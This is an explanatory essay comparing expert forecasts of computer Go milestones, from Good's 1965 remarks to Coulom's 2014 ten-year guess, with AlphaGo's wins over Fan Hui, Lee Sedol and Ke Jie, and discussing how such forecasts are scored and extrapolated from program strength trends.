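# Expert forecasts of computer Go and other narrow AI milestones, compared with when they arrived

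## What counts as a milestone, a forecast and an arrival

In 2014 a leading computer Go programmer guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

Experts have also forecast when machines would translate, write code, fold laundry or win at poker. Each of these forecasts concerns a narrow milestone, meaning a single, described task that an AI system either can or cannot yet do. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check whether narrow milestones have tended to arrive earlier or later than experts expected. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a forecast and as an arrival, and most of the difficulties in deciding that already arise in Go.

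### The game, and why chess methods failed at it

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on a crossing of a grid. A player who surrounds enemy stones captures them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Beginners often learn on a grid of 9 by 9 lines, while the official board has 19 by 19. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), the ranks start at 30 kyu for a beginner and improve as the kyu number falls, then rise through the amateur dan ranks to 7 and the professional dan ranks to 9. A weaker player can take handicap stones, which are free moves at the opening, and the number needed for an even game is a useful measure of the gap between the players.

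A chess program searches through legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, as far ahead as the computer can manage. It drops lines where one side plays obviously badly, and scores the final positions of the others by adding up the values of the pieces and the squares they stand on. The same method worked for checkers and Othello. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained why it did not carry over to Go. A chess player has roughly 40 moves to choose from at each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A game of Go also lasts some 350 moves. They thought scoring positions was an even bigger problem. Unlike a queen, which is valuable almost anywhere on the board, a single Go stone is worth very little. The value of a position depends on which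 groups of stones will eventually live or die, which even strong players have to judge by feel as well as by calculation.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up around 2005, replaces the scoring with random games. The program follows the tree of moves it has examined so far until it reaches a position at the edge, then plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It adds the result to the record of every position along the path, attaches a new position to the tree, and begins again. After many thousands of rounds, it can compare moves by their share of wins. If random games after move A end in a win 73 per cent of the time and after move B only 54 per cent, A looks better. The program gives promising moves more trials, and it usually ends by playing the move with the most wins, since 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials are safer evidence than 7 in 10.

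The method made Go programs much stronger. In August 2009 Fuego, developed by Schaeffer and Müller's group at the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on the small board without a handicap. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on the full board with a four-stone handicap, a result that Schaeffer and colleagues rated as the level of a very strong amateur. Machines had therefore "beaten a professional at Go" twice before AlphaGo existed, and a forecast that didn't specify the board size or handicap would have come true years earlier than its author meant.

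AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). The policy network learned to pick out the few moves worth examining, first from 30 million moves in games by human experts and then from games against itself. The value network learned to estimate the winner from the position on the board, a judgement that earlier programmers had given up on. AlphaGo lost one of its 500 games against the best other programs, and it beat them even when they had four free moves.

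### Three matches and their dates

AlphaGo played its first match against a professional on 5–9 October 2015, beating Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, by five games to nil. The match was played in private, and DeepMind announced it only on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in *Nature*. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016. On 23–27 May 2017 a later version won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

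A milestone's arrival date is the date of the first public demonstration that meets its wording. For a forecast about beating a professional on the full board without a handicap, that date is January 2016, when the Fan Hui result became public. The 2014 guess was about beating a top player, and Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was some way below that level. Jonathan Schaeffer said after the announcement that the real achievement would come against a player in the true top echelon. Lee Sedol was such a player, so the arrival date for the 2014 guess is March 2016.

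For a forecast about surpassing every human player, the relevant result is Ke Jie's defeat, but three games are too small a sample to quite settle the question. Grace addressed this by using a later result. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11 games out of 100, the new one should beat him more often than not, since odds of 89 to 11 in one pairing cancel odds of 11 to 89 in the other. This assumes that relative strength is consistent across opponents, but the May version probably exceeded 11 per cent easily, having just won three games out of three. Grace concluded that 2017 was a reasonable date for play at the top human level.

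In the best-known survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, after Lee Sedol had lost. AlphaGo had trained on vastly more games, so none of the three matches counts as reaching this milestone.

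Loose wording also affects the best-known claim about how early AlphaGo was. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, called the defeat of Fan Hui "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Google DeepMind's history of the program, *AlphaGo*, applies the same decade to the match with Lee Sedol, as does Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary. These statements come from people who built the program, and they name no forecaster and give no date for the forecast. They also don't distinguish how far ahead the forecast looked from how early the milestone arrived. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 2014 would point to 2024, so an arrival in 2016 would be eight years early.

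### Measuring how far off a forecast was

Few forecasters mean one exact year when they predict a milestone. A forecaster might give it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within three years, 50 per cent within eight and 90 per cent within twenty. The median forecast is eight years, because the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived by then.

There is more than one way to calculate a group's median forecast, and the results can differ. Suppose three people have medians of 4, 10 and 40 years, and put the chance of arrival within ten years at 70, 50 and 10 per cent. The middle of their three medians is 10 years. But their average probability of arrival within ten years is 43 per cent, so the median of their pooled forecast is later than year ten. Grace and colleagues pooled forecasts by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves and finding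 the year at which the average reached 50 per cent. A few people with very distant dates can make this figure much later than the typical respondent's median.

The signed error is the arrival date minus the forecast date, so a negative error means the milestone arrived earlier than forecast. If the median forecast is 2020 and the milestone arrives in 2023, the error is +3 years; if it arrives in 2018, the error is −2. The 2014 guess about Go has an error of about −8 years. Which match to count is open to dispute, but counting the one against Ke Jie gives −7, which is still earlier than forecast.

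The Brier score can be calculated at a set date even if a milestone has not arrived, which is not possible with signed errors, and it takes account of how confident the forecaster was. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if not. If a forecaster gave three milestones chances of 80, 30 and 60 per cent of arriving by the end of a certain year, and only the first arrived, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.16. A perfect score is 0. A person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a person who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Levermore (2023) used both figures as baselines when scoring the 2016 survey in a post for the research group Rethink Priorities.

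These baselines are easy to beat, though. Suppose three of ten milestones arrive by the checking date. A forecaster with a good sense of the overall pace, but no idea which three will arrive, can give each one a 30 per cent chance and score 0.21. A score a little under 0.25 can therefore come from knowing roughly how many milestones will arrive, without any insight into individual ones. The Brier score also can't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little, because giving 20 per cent to events that all happen yields 0.64, and so does giving 80 per cent to events that all fail to happen.

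### Feasible, demonstrated, deployed

Researchers who answered the 2016 survey estimated when each task would be feasible, not when someone would do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. As Levermore noted, completing a task shows that it was feasible, but a feasible task may go undone. For example, playing new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans, one of the survey's 32 milestones, could be feasible for years while every laboratory with the means worked on something else.

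Secrecy adds to the gap between reaching a milestone and the public learning of it. Between 9 October 2015 and 27 January 2016, a program existed that could beat a professional Go player, but only a small circle knew enough to score a forecast about it correctly. That delay was under four months. Nobody can give a general figure for results that companies never publish.

Deployment usually comes later still, and depends on price, law and customers as well as the technology. Another item in the survey was a telephone banking service that performs as well as human operators and annoys callers no more than they do. A laboratory could demonstrate such a system on a test set of calls long before any bank replaced its operators with it.

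In an invented example, researchers forecast that a task will be feasible in 2020, and they are exactly right. A laboratory starts on it late and demonstrates it in 2022, and ordinary businesses use it from 2027. The signed error is 0, +2 or +7 years, depending on which event the scorer uses, but only the first measures the forecast the researchers were asked to make. Since nobody can observe feasibility directly, scorers use public demonstrations instead, which makes forecasts of feasibility look more optimistic than they were. Levermore partly corrected for this. He wrote about six and a half years after the survey but checked only what respondents had expected within five and a half, which left a laboratory one year to build the system. The extra year helps when work is slow, but not when no one attempted the task.

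### Milestones that are still open

Some milestones are still open (not yet reached) on any scoring day, and leaving them out biases the result towards "earlier than expected". In 2024, for example, a milestone with a median forecast of 2035 has either arrived at least eleven years early or not arrived. Anyone who looks only at arrivals will therefore find that every long-range forecast in the collection was too cautious.

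Here are five invented milestones, with forecasts made in 2016. The scorer works at the end of 2024 and can see the third and fourth columns only for milestones that have arrived by then.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Eventual arrival | Eventual signed error | What the scorer knows at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2019 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 2022 | 2026 | +4 | open; +3 or more |
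| C | 2028 | 2023 | −5 | −5 |
| D | 2030 | 2033 | +3 | open; −5 or more |
| E | 2035 | 2034 | −1 | open; −10 or more |

The five eventual errors add up to zero, so these forecasters had no overall bias toward early or late dates. But the scorer sees only two arrivals, which came an average of three years earlier than forecast. By the end of 2026 milestone B has also arrived, and the average error shrinks to −0.7 years. It reaches zero only when E arrives in 2034, eighteen years after the forecasts.

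One remedy is to look only at milestones whose median date has passed. By the end of 2024 these are A, which came early, and B, which is late. This is a fair test of whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, because about half of the milestones should arrive by their median dates if the medians are sound. But it excludes C, which was a real surprise, and it still can't show how late B will be.

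If the forecasters gave probabilities, the scorer can include all five milestones. Suppose that in 2016 they put the chances of arrival by the end of 2024 at 70 per cent for A, 60 for B, 35 for C, 25 for D and 10 for E. These add up to 200 per cent, or two expected arrivals, and two milestones, A and C, did arrive by then. The Brier score is 0.19. The forecasters had the overall pace right but the order partly wrong, since they thought B likelier than C. The average of −3 years came entirely from leaving out the milestones that had not arrived.

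## What individual experts said about Go

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was the programmer who guessed ten years in 2014. His guess has become the standard example of how badly experts misjudged Go, but some other people's forecasts were right.

### Statements from 1965 to 2015

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) thought it would be even harder to program a computer to play a reasonable game of Go than of chess. In *The Mystery of Go*, an article for *New Scientist*, he argued that the programmer would have to write down the principles of good strategy, which depend more on judgement in Go. An experienced player may like a move because it looks influential, or dislike it because it is too timid, but often can't explain why to a beginner. Good saw hardly any progress in turning such judgements into numbers. He mentioned a learning program as an alternative, which is roughly the approach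 DeepMind took fifty years later. He gave no date, so his statement has no signed error.

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spoke to the *New York Times* in 1997, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, and maybe longer. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. This was good evidence of how weak the programs were, but not of how fast they were improving. After Lee Sedol's defeat, Hut told the same journalist, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," in an article that the *Deccan Herald* reprinted. The defeat came about 81 years earlier than his hundred-year estimate.

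Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was far more optimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) he wrote that a machine of world-champion level could be built within ten years by brute force, meaning the deep search that had worked for chess. Hsu tried to show with calculations that the usual objections could be met:

- **Too many moves.** A program can stop examining a move as soon as another is clearly better. It can also check whether a player is so far ahead that they could skip a turn and still be winning, in which case the line needs no deeper search. Hsu estimated that the two shortcuts together reduce the effective number of choices to its fourth root, so that 200 possible moves cost about as much to search as four.
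- **Positions that are hard to score.** The program would work out once whether a group of stones lived or died, store the answer, and reuse it elsewhere in the tree as long as nothing relevant had changed.
- **Speed.** Hsu expected a hundredfold gain from a modern single-chip version of Deep Blue, another hundredfold from running 480 such chips together, and another from ten years of progress in chip-making. That makes a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

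The ten years ran out in October 2017. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol nineteen months earlier, and Ke Jie five months earlier.

Coulom made his guess in early 2014, just after Crazy Stone had beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, who was writing about computer Go for *Wired*, asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces his answer, "I think maybe ten years. But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz added that even ten years might be too optimistic. He also quoted Will Lockhart, the director of a documentary about Go, who thought it an open question whether a machine would ever win without a handicap.

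Schaeffer and colleagues, the developers of Fuego, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2014 that progress had slowed over the past few years, but that programs would "eventually" play as well as the human grand masters. This happened in under two years, but because they gave no date, their forecast would have been equally correct if it had taken until 2050.

Michael Bowling had developed the program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker. At a 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the researcher Miles Brundage asked him how long it would be before a superhuman Go program existed. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage reported the conversation in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol began. The forecast was therefore published only after Fan Hui's defeat was public, and it depends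 on Brundage's memory.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Year implied | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | January 1965 | Go will be harder to program than chess | none | none |
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years before a computer beats humans, maybe longer | 2097 or later | −81 years or more |
| Hsu | October 2007 | A world-champion-level machine within ten years | 2017 at the latest | −1.6 years from the deadline (Lee Sedol) or −0.4 (Ke Jie) |
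| Coulom | early 2014 | Maybe ten years until a machine wins without a handicap | 2024 | −8 years |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | July 2014 | Programs will eventually match the best humans | none | none |
| Bowling | 2015 | A superhuman program in at most five years | 2020 at the latest | about −3 years from the deadline (Ke Jie) |

All the errors in the table are negative, but not all of them mean that the milestone came as a surprise. Hsu and Bowling gave deadlines, and the machine met both. Neither man gave a median, the date by which he thought the milestone was as likely as not to have arrived. If Hsu's median was 2014, for example, AlphaGo arrived about two years after it. Only Hut and Coulom named a period that turned out too long, and both hedged, Hut with "may" and Coulom with "maybe".

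### Right date, wrong method

Hsu was nearly right about the date but wrong about the method. He wanted search to replace judgement, while AlphaGo used neural networks for judgement and Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. According to Levinovitz, Hsu speculated in 2007 that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in any machine that beat the best players. Others already disagreed. A reply on the blog Numenware, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, called Monte Carlo search the most promising direction.

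If his forecast was that someone would build a brute-force champion by October 2017, it failed. He had worked out the date from a chain of estimates about pruning, stored results and chip speeds. AlphaGo didn't follow his brute-force plan, so its success can't confirm those estimates.

Part of Hsu's reasoning still holds, though. He expected growth in computing power to bring the best human players within reach during the decade, and hardware mattered a great deal to AlphaGo. Brundage pointed out that when DeepMind tested the program on different amounts of hardware, its play ranged from amateur to professional level. He doubted that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier. A forecaster who only tracks the growth of computing power can get a date roughly right without knowing which method will use it. Coulom was working with one of the methods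 AlphaGo used, but his forecast was off by eight years.

Luck is hard to rule out with a single forecast. Hsu and Coulom both said ten years, about seven years apart, so they could not both be close. Ten years is also a natural guess for a problem that looks solvable but that nobody yet knows how to solve. Hsu had a reason to be hopeful, because he was organising a student project to test his ideas, and he ended by saying only that he wouldn't bet against success within the decade. His forecast looked bad in 2014, when most of the ten years had gone and the best program still needed a four-stone handicap. Levinovitz cited it to show why Coulom was wise to be wary of predicting.

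### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel discussion at the event, the moderator asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, a co-inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, answered first. He recalled an old poll about chess in which he thought everyone else had been too optimistic, and he was very pessimistic about Go.

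The moderator then asked the audience for a show of hands on how long the problem would take to solve, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. People raised their hands at several of the longer periods, and a fair number did at ten years. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten years, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months later.

The poll was a poor way to find out what these eminent people believed, because "ninety years" could mean "about 90 years from now" or "at some point in the next 90 years". On the second reading, everyone who raised a hand at any stage was right, and a person who expected a machine to win within five years should have raised a hand at every call. Some people in the audience seem to have understood it that way at ten years and then lowered their hands at "less than ten", perhaps because they thought the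 moderator now meant much less than ten.

Calling the numbers downwards probably made the poll less reliable by pushing answers towards long forecasts. People who hear "90" and "80" first tend to treat those as normal answers, and anyone with a short forecast had to wait until nearly everyone else had answered. Thompson had also just warned the audience about optimism. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they expected Go to remain too hard for computers for a century, or perhaps only because they didn't want to guess in public.

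The audience's expertise was also in computing generally. Few of them would have followed Go programs closely enough to know of recent results that gave less reason to laugh. Earlier that year the program Zen had beaten a leading professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* described Zen as beating extremely strong amateurs, though not yet professionals on even terms.

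Even after these allowances, the people in that room were probably too pessimistic. Confusion about the wording can explain why so few hands were up at the end, but it doesn't explain the laughter. It is harder to say how far off the group was. A person who meant "about ten years" had an error of −6 years and a person who meant "about fifty" had an error of −46, but nobody counted the hands, so the group's median can't be calculated.

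### How one guess became expert opinion

When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat in January 2016, it wrote in its blog post that "experts" had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Google's program had mastered Go a decade earlier than expected. Irpan (2016), who had studied Monte Carlo tree search for two semesters, collected these statements a day later. The only expert he found quoted making such a prediction was Coulom, in *Wired*. DeepMind's *Nature* paper cites sources for its own version of the claim, and its reference list includes Levinovitz's article.

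To the extent that the claim rests on Coulom, it changes his answer considerably. It attributes one person's forecast to "experts", replaces his "maybe ten years" with "at least" ten, and omits his remark about disliking predictions. It also leaves out that he was counting from 2014, so a reader who sees "another 10 years" in January 2016 will think of 2026 instead of 2024.

Before AlphaGo was known, Big Think summarised Levinovitz's article by saying that experts predicted computer dominance in Go was at least ten years away, mostly because the moves of top professionals become less predictable. The article did include the finding about professionals' moves, by the cognitive scientist Michael Harré, but he was describing how people play and didn't give a date. The "at least" may have come from Levinovitz's own comment that ten years could be too optimistic.

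Irpan also thought it unfair to quote Coulom without saying when he spoke. In December 2014, months after the interview, DeepMind released a paper on a neural network that had learned to predict the next move in expert games. The network was right 55.2 per cent of the time, better than any earlier predictor. It also chose a move in a few milliseconds without any search, while other programs searched for about five seconds. Ten days earlier, Clark and Storkey had released a similar paper with weaker results. DeepMind's network didn't beat the best existing programs, but Irpan thought the obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search without making the search too slow. He therefore found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". Bowling's estimate of at most five years dates from 2015, after both papers.

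So Coulom's error may be partly due to news he didn't have yet. This defence has limits, since Irpan wrote it the day after the announcement, when the path to AlphaGo was easier to see than it had been a year before. The techniques behind AlphaGo were also already known in May 2014. Under the blog post that reproduced Coulom's answer, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, but added that this approach would not produce the best Go programs.

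### Was there a consensus to overturn?

Brundage doubted that experts had agreed on a forecast of a decade. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey them, and he thought the claim rested on "cherry-picked" opinions. He contrasted Coulom's forecast with Bowling's forecast of five years, and recalled that he and others had said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. He also cited Alex Champandard, who remembered that game AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. He also noted that Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs in 2011 and predicted the date to within a year.

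Brundage seems to be right on the main point. Coulom is the only specialist here who, before the Fan Hui news, expected it to take ten more years. Hut worked in another field and spoke in 1997, and the 2012 audience gave no usable number. The closest to independent support comes from Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who told Smithsonian Magazine that he hadn't been expecting the result for "between five and ten years". This is a weaker claim than "at least a decade", and Diamond made it after he knew the outcome.

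But Brundage's own examples have the same weakness as the ones he criticised. He had disagreed with Coulom in public, and he listed people who shared his view. Bowling's remark was published after Fan Hui had lost. The experts Champandard described had talked about what a large company could do if it tried, which isn't a forecast of when one would. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo surprised some experts, and that people like Coulom were "hardly ignorant" of the field. He showed that nobody had established a consensus that the milestone was ten or more years away. Establishing a consensus on a shorter period would also have required a survey, and there wasn't one.

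Quotations like these are biased evidence because people select them, both before and after the event. Before it, journalists look for remarks that fit their articles. The *New York Times* article that quoted Hut was about why humans would long remain champions at Go, and Levinovitz was writing about a game that computers still had no chance of winning. Neither writer had much reason to quote someone who expected a machine to win soon. After the event, people repeat the remarks that the outcome has made striking.

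Suppose that in 2014 seven programmers had given median forecasts of 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 15 years, and the machine won after two. The middle programmer's error is −4 years. If later articles quote only the two most pessimistic programmers, readers see errors of −8 and −13. If the machine had instead taken twenty years, writers would have quoted the programmer who said three and concluded that experts are always too optimistic about AI. In both cases the quotations show the right direction of the error for that milestone but exaggerate its size. They are even less useful for comparing milestones, because writers rarely cover forecasts that turned out about right.

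### Just before the Lee Sedol match

The Fan Hui result gave everyone much better evidence. AI researcher Bart Selman told the Future of Life Institute, in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach. But in a comment that Silver and Hassabis included in their announcement, Lee Sedol said he was confident that he could win the coming match.

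This was more reasonable than it looks now. Fan Hui was much weaker than Lee, and the 5–0 score left out five informal games with less time per move, two of which Fan Hui had won. Anyone judging AlphaGo by its October games could easily think that Lee would beat it. But the program had five more months to improve before it played him. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at that winter's AAAI conference that the team was working on every part of the program, and DeepMind had hired Fan Hui to help. Only people inside the company could compare the new version with the old one. Still, not every Go player outside DeepMind expected Lee to win. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), one member had predicted that AlphaGo would win all five games.

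Brundage made his own forecast from DeepMind's published tests, which reported AlphaGo's Elo rating (a measure of strength based on game results) with different numbers of graphics processors at two seconds per move. He extrapolated the trend to the rough equivalent of five minutes per move, closer to the match conditions, and got a rating of about 3,500, which was Lee's level. He assumed that extra computation would keep raising the rating as much at higher levels as it had at lower ones, and he didn't account for any improvement to the program itself since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

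On 22 December 2015, five weeks before the Fan Hui news, a question about Go opened on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability forecasts. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) had 131 forecasters, and their combined forecast ended at 90 per cent. The match with Fan Hui didn't count because it had taken place in 2015. A win over any professional during 2016 would have counted, so 90 per cent isn't quite the chance they gave AlphaGo against Lee.

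The site's scores allow a rough estimate of what the forecasters thought before the news. A constant forecast of 50 per cent has a baseline score of 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A steady 90 per cent would have scored about 85, but the average score over the ten weeks to 1 March was −4.4. If the combined forecast jumped to 90 per cent on the day of the announcement and stayed there, it must have averaged a little under 30 per cent before. Someone who gave each coming year that chance would have a median arrival date about two years away, or roughly the start of 2018. That is later than the event but much sooner than a decade away. The estimate depends on the assumed jump. It also concerns amateurs who chose to answer a question about any professional, an easier target than the one put to Coulom.

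A later recollection also fits the shorter figure better. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described AlphaGo's victories as among the more unexpected events in AI history, but said people had expected them to take only "a few more years".

Another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, had a question about the match itself, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). It had 571 forecasters, and the final forecast was 98 per cent for AlphaGo. That figure is weak evidence of what forecasters expected before the match, because the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games ahead and needed only one more win.

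By then some forecasters had begun to overestimate AlphaGo. After the second game, 73 people had a combined forecast of 25 per cent on Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, or about 9 per cent for each game if the three were independent. Lee went on to win the fourth game.

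## Forecasts from the trend in Go programs' strength

Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of the Go program Aya, made his 2011 forecast by extending the trend in programs' strength. The method needs a scale that covers both people and programs, the rate at which programs are improving, and the gap between them and the best players. Dividing the gap by the rate gives the time until programs catch up. If the best players are four stones ahead and programs gain one stone a year, programs should catch up in four years.

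Go suits forecasts based on trends because handicap stones directly measure the gap in strength between programs and human players. But nobody knew precisely how large the gap was or how fast it was closing, and a small change in either estimate moves the forecast date by years.

### The strength record up to 2015

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered several measures of Go programs' strength and found that the programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the early evidence comes from prizes offered by the Ing Foundation, which held a yearly computer Go tournament between 1985 and 2000. The winning program could then play three trainee professionals, typically in their early teens, and earned a prize if it won at least two of the three games. Each further prize required a smaller handicap. According to the list of human–computer games that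 Nick Wedd kept at computer-go.info, programs won prizes with handicaps of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997, but never with nine. The winning handicap therefore fell by one stone a year from 1991 to 1997, or by two-thirds of a stone a year if the period is extended to the last attempt in 2000.

Better evidence begins around 2009, when strong programs were playing regularly on the KGS Go Server, which ranks players by their results. Zen reached 1 dan soon after it first appeared there, according to the report on the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament*. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, Go forum member yoyoma reported that Zen first held 3 dan steadily in August 2010 and had reached 5 dan by June 2011. yoyoma's *Computers reach 6d on KGS* announced in March 2012 that Zen was competitive at 6 dan. Zen reached 7 dan almost four years later, on 28 January 2016, the day after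 DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

Games against professionals follow much the same pattern. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. In February 2009 it won one of four games against the 9-dan Chou Chun-hsun with seven stones. Zen beat a 6-dan professional with five stones in August 2011, and on 17 March 2012 it beat the 9-dan Masaki Takemiya twice, first with five stones and then with four. The best programs still needed four stones in 2013, 2014 and 2015. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, another 9-dan, lost to DolBaram when he gave it four stones but beat Crazy Stone when he gave it three. Apart from AlphaGo, no program on Wedd's list beat a professional with fewer than four stones until 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended.

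Both records have flaws. The server ranks come from fast games, with about 15 seconds for each move, and yoyoma estimated that programs played about one stone worse at more normal time limits. The programs also ran on very different hardware. MoGo's nine-stone win in 2008 used a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, while Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones a month later on eight cores. Zen started on KGS with four cores and reached 5 dan on a 26-core cluster, so part of its rise came from bigger machines.

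A program's results also depend on how well its opponent knows its weaknesses. In 1995 HandTalk beat two of three strong youth players with 13 stones, but in 1998 a 5-kyu amateur who had studied its weaknesses gave it an even larger handicap and won. Wedd thought this was less of a problem from 2008, because programs that use Monte Carlo search play with some randomness, so an opponent can rarely make them repeat a blunder.

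### The sum from 2012 and from 2014

A forecaster who combines server ranks with handicap games must convert one into the other. In computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd counted one amateur dan as one handicap stone but one professional dan as a third of a stone, because professionals are much closer together in strength. This puts a 9-dan professional at 9 dan on the amateur scale. He also counted a four-stone handicap as three and a half stones.

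By these rules, Zen's four-stone win against Takemiya puts it at about 5.5 dan in March 2012. This agrees well with its server rank that week, which was 6 dan in fast games and so perhaps 5 in slower ones. Zen was therefore about 3.5 stones weaker than a 9-dan professional. At a gain of one stone a year, a program should have reached that professional's level in September 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol half a year later, in March 2016.

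In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, also a 9-dan, with a four-stone handicap, and Zen lost to him with the same handicap. The gap was still about 3.5 stones, so the same calculation from that date gives September 2017, a year and a half after AlphaGo arrived.

The table gives the forecasts for other gaps and rates. In each cell, the first year is the forecast from March 2012 and the second is the forecast from March 2014.

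| Gap to the best players | Half a stone a year | One stone a year | One and a half stones a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 stones | 2017 / 2019 | 2014 / 2016 | 2013 / 2015 |
| 3.5 stones | 2019 / 2021 | 2015 / 2017 | 2014 / 2016 |
| 4.5 stones | 2021 / 2023 | 2016 / 2018 | 2015 / 2017 |
| 5.5 stones | 2023 / 2025 | 2017 / 2019 | 2015 / 2017 |

If programs gain one stone a year, each stone of error in the estimated gap moves the forecast date by a year. An error of one or two stones is quite possible, because 9 dan players differ in strength, the best of them are better than Takemiya or Yoda were at the time, and a program can win a single exhibition game by luck. Most of these reasons point to a wider gap, so the table's range of gaps extends further above the estimate than below it.

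The assumed rate of improvement affects the forecast more. Between August 2008 and March 2012 the handicap fell from nine stones to four, or 1.4 stones a year. Between March 2012 and March 2014 it didn't fall at all, and if the trend of those two years alone continued, programs would never reach professional strength. A longer period gives a different rate again. Wedd placed HandTalk at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997, ten and a half ranks below Zen in March 2012, so programs gained about 0.7 ranks a year over those fourteen years. At that rate, they would close a gap of 3.5 stones by the start of 2017.

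Someone who made this calculation in 2014 could thus have defended any year from 2015 to 2025. Coulom's forecast of ten years falls near the end of that range. Closing the gap in ten years would require a gain of about a third of a stone a year, and Zen's server rank rose by about a quarter of a dan a year between March 2012 and January 2016. Coulom gave no sign of having calculated his forecast, but a pessimist who believed the recent slowdown was real and extrapolated from the slower rate would have reached a similar one.

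### Forecasts that people made from the trend

According to Brundage, Yamashita extrapolated from the trend as of 2011 and expected programs to become superhuman in four years, in 2015. His error is about +1 year measured against the Lee Sedol match and about +2 years against Ke Jie's defeat. He was slightly too optimistic, unlike nearly everyone else with a well-known Go forecast. Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise around the start of 2015, because progress had slowed by then.

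Grace was studying how algorithms improve, not trying to predict a date for Go, but her rate of one stone a year is still the most useful number published before the event. The same report includes the server ratings needed to estimate the gap, and the central column of the table above follows from them.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same rate but got a very different answer. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he mentioned that Zen had reached 6 dan in 2012, wrote that programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year, and thought that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade if this continued. His error is about −8 years, the same as Coulom's, if the decade starts in 2014, and −6 if it starts in 2012.

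Since the rate was reasonable, the problem must be the size of the gap. A decade at one dan a year implies a gap of ten dan. By Wedd's rules, the nine professional ranks together cover less than three stones, but counting each as a full step above the amateur ranks would give roughly ten dan. Bostrom may have had other reasons for caution, such as expecting progress to get harder near the top.

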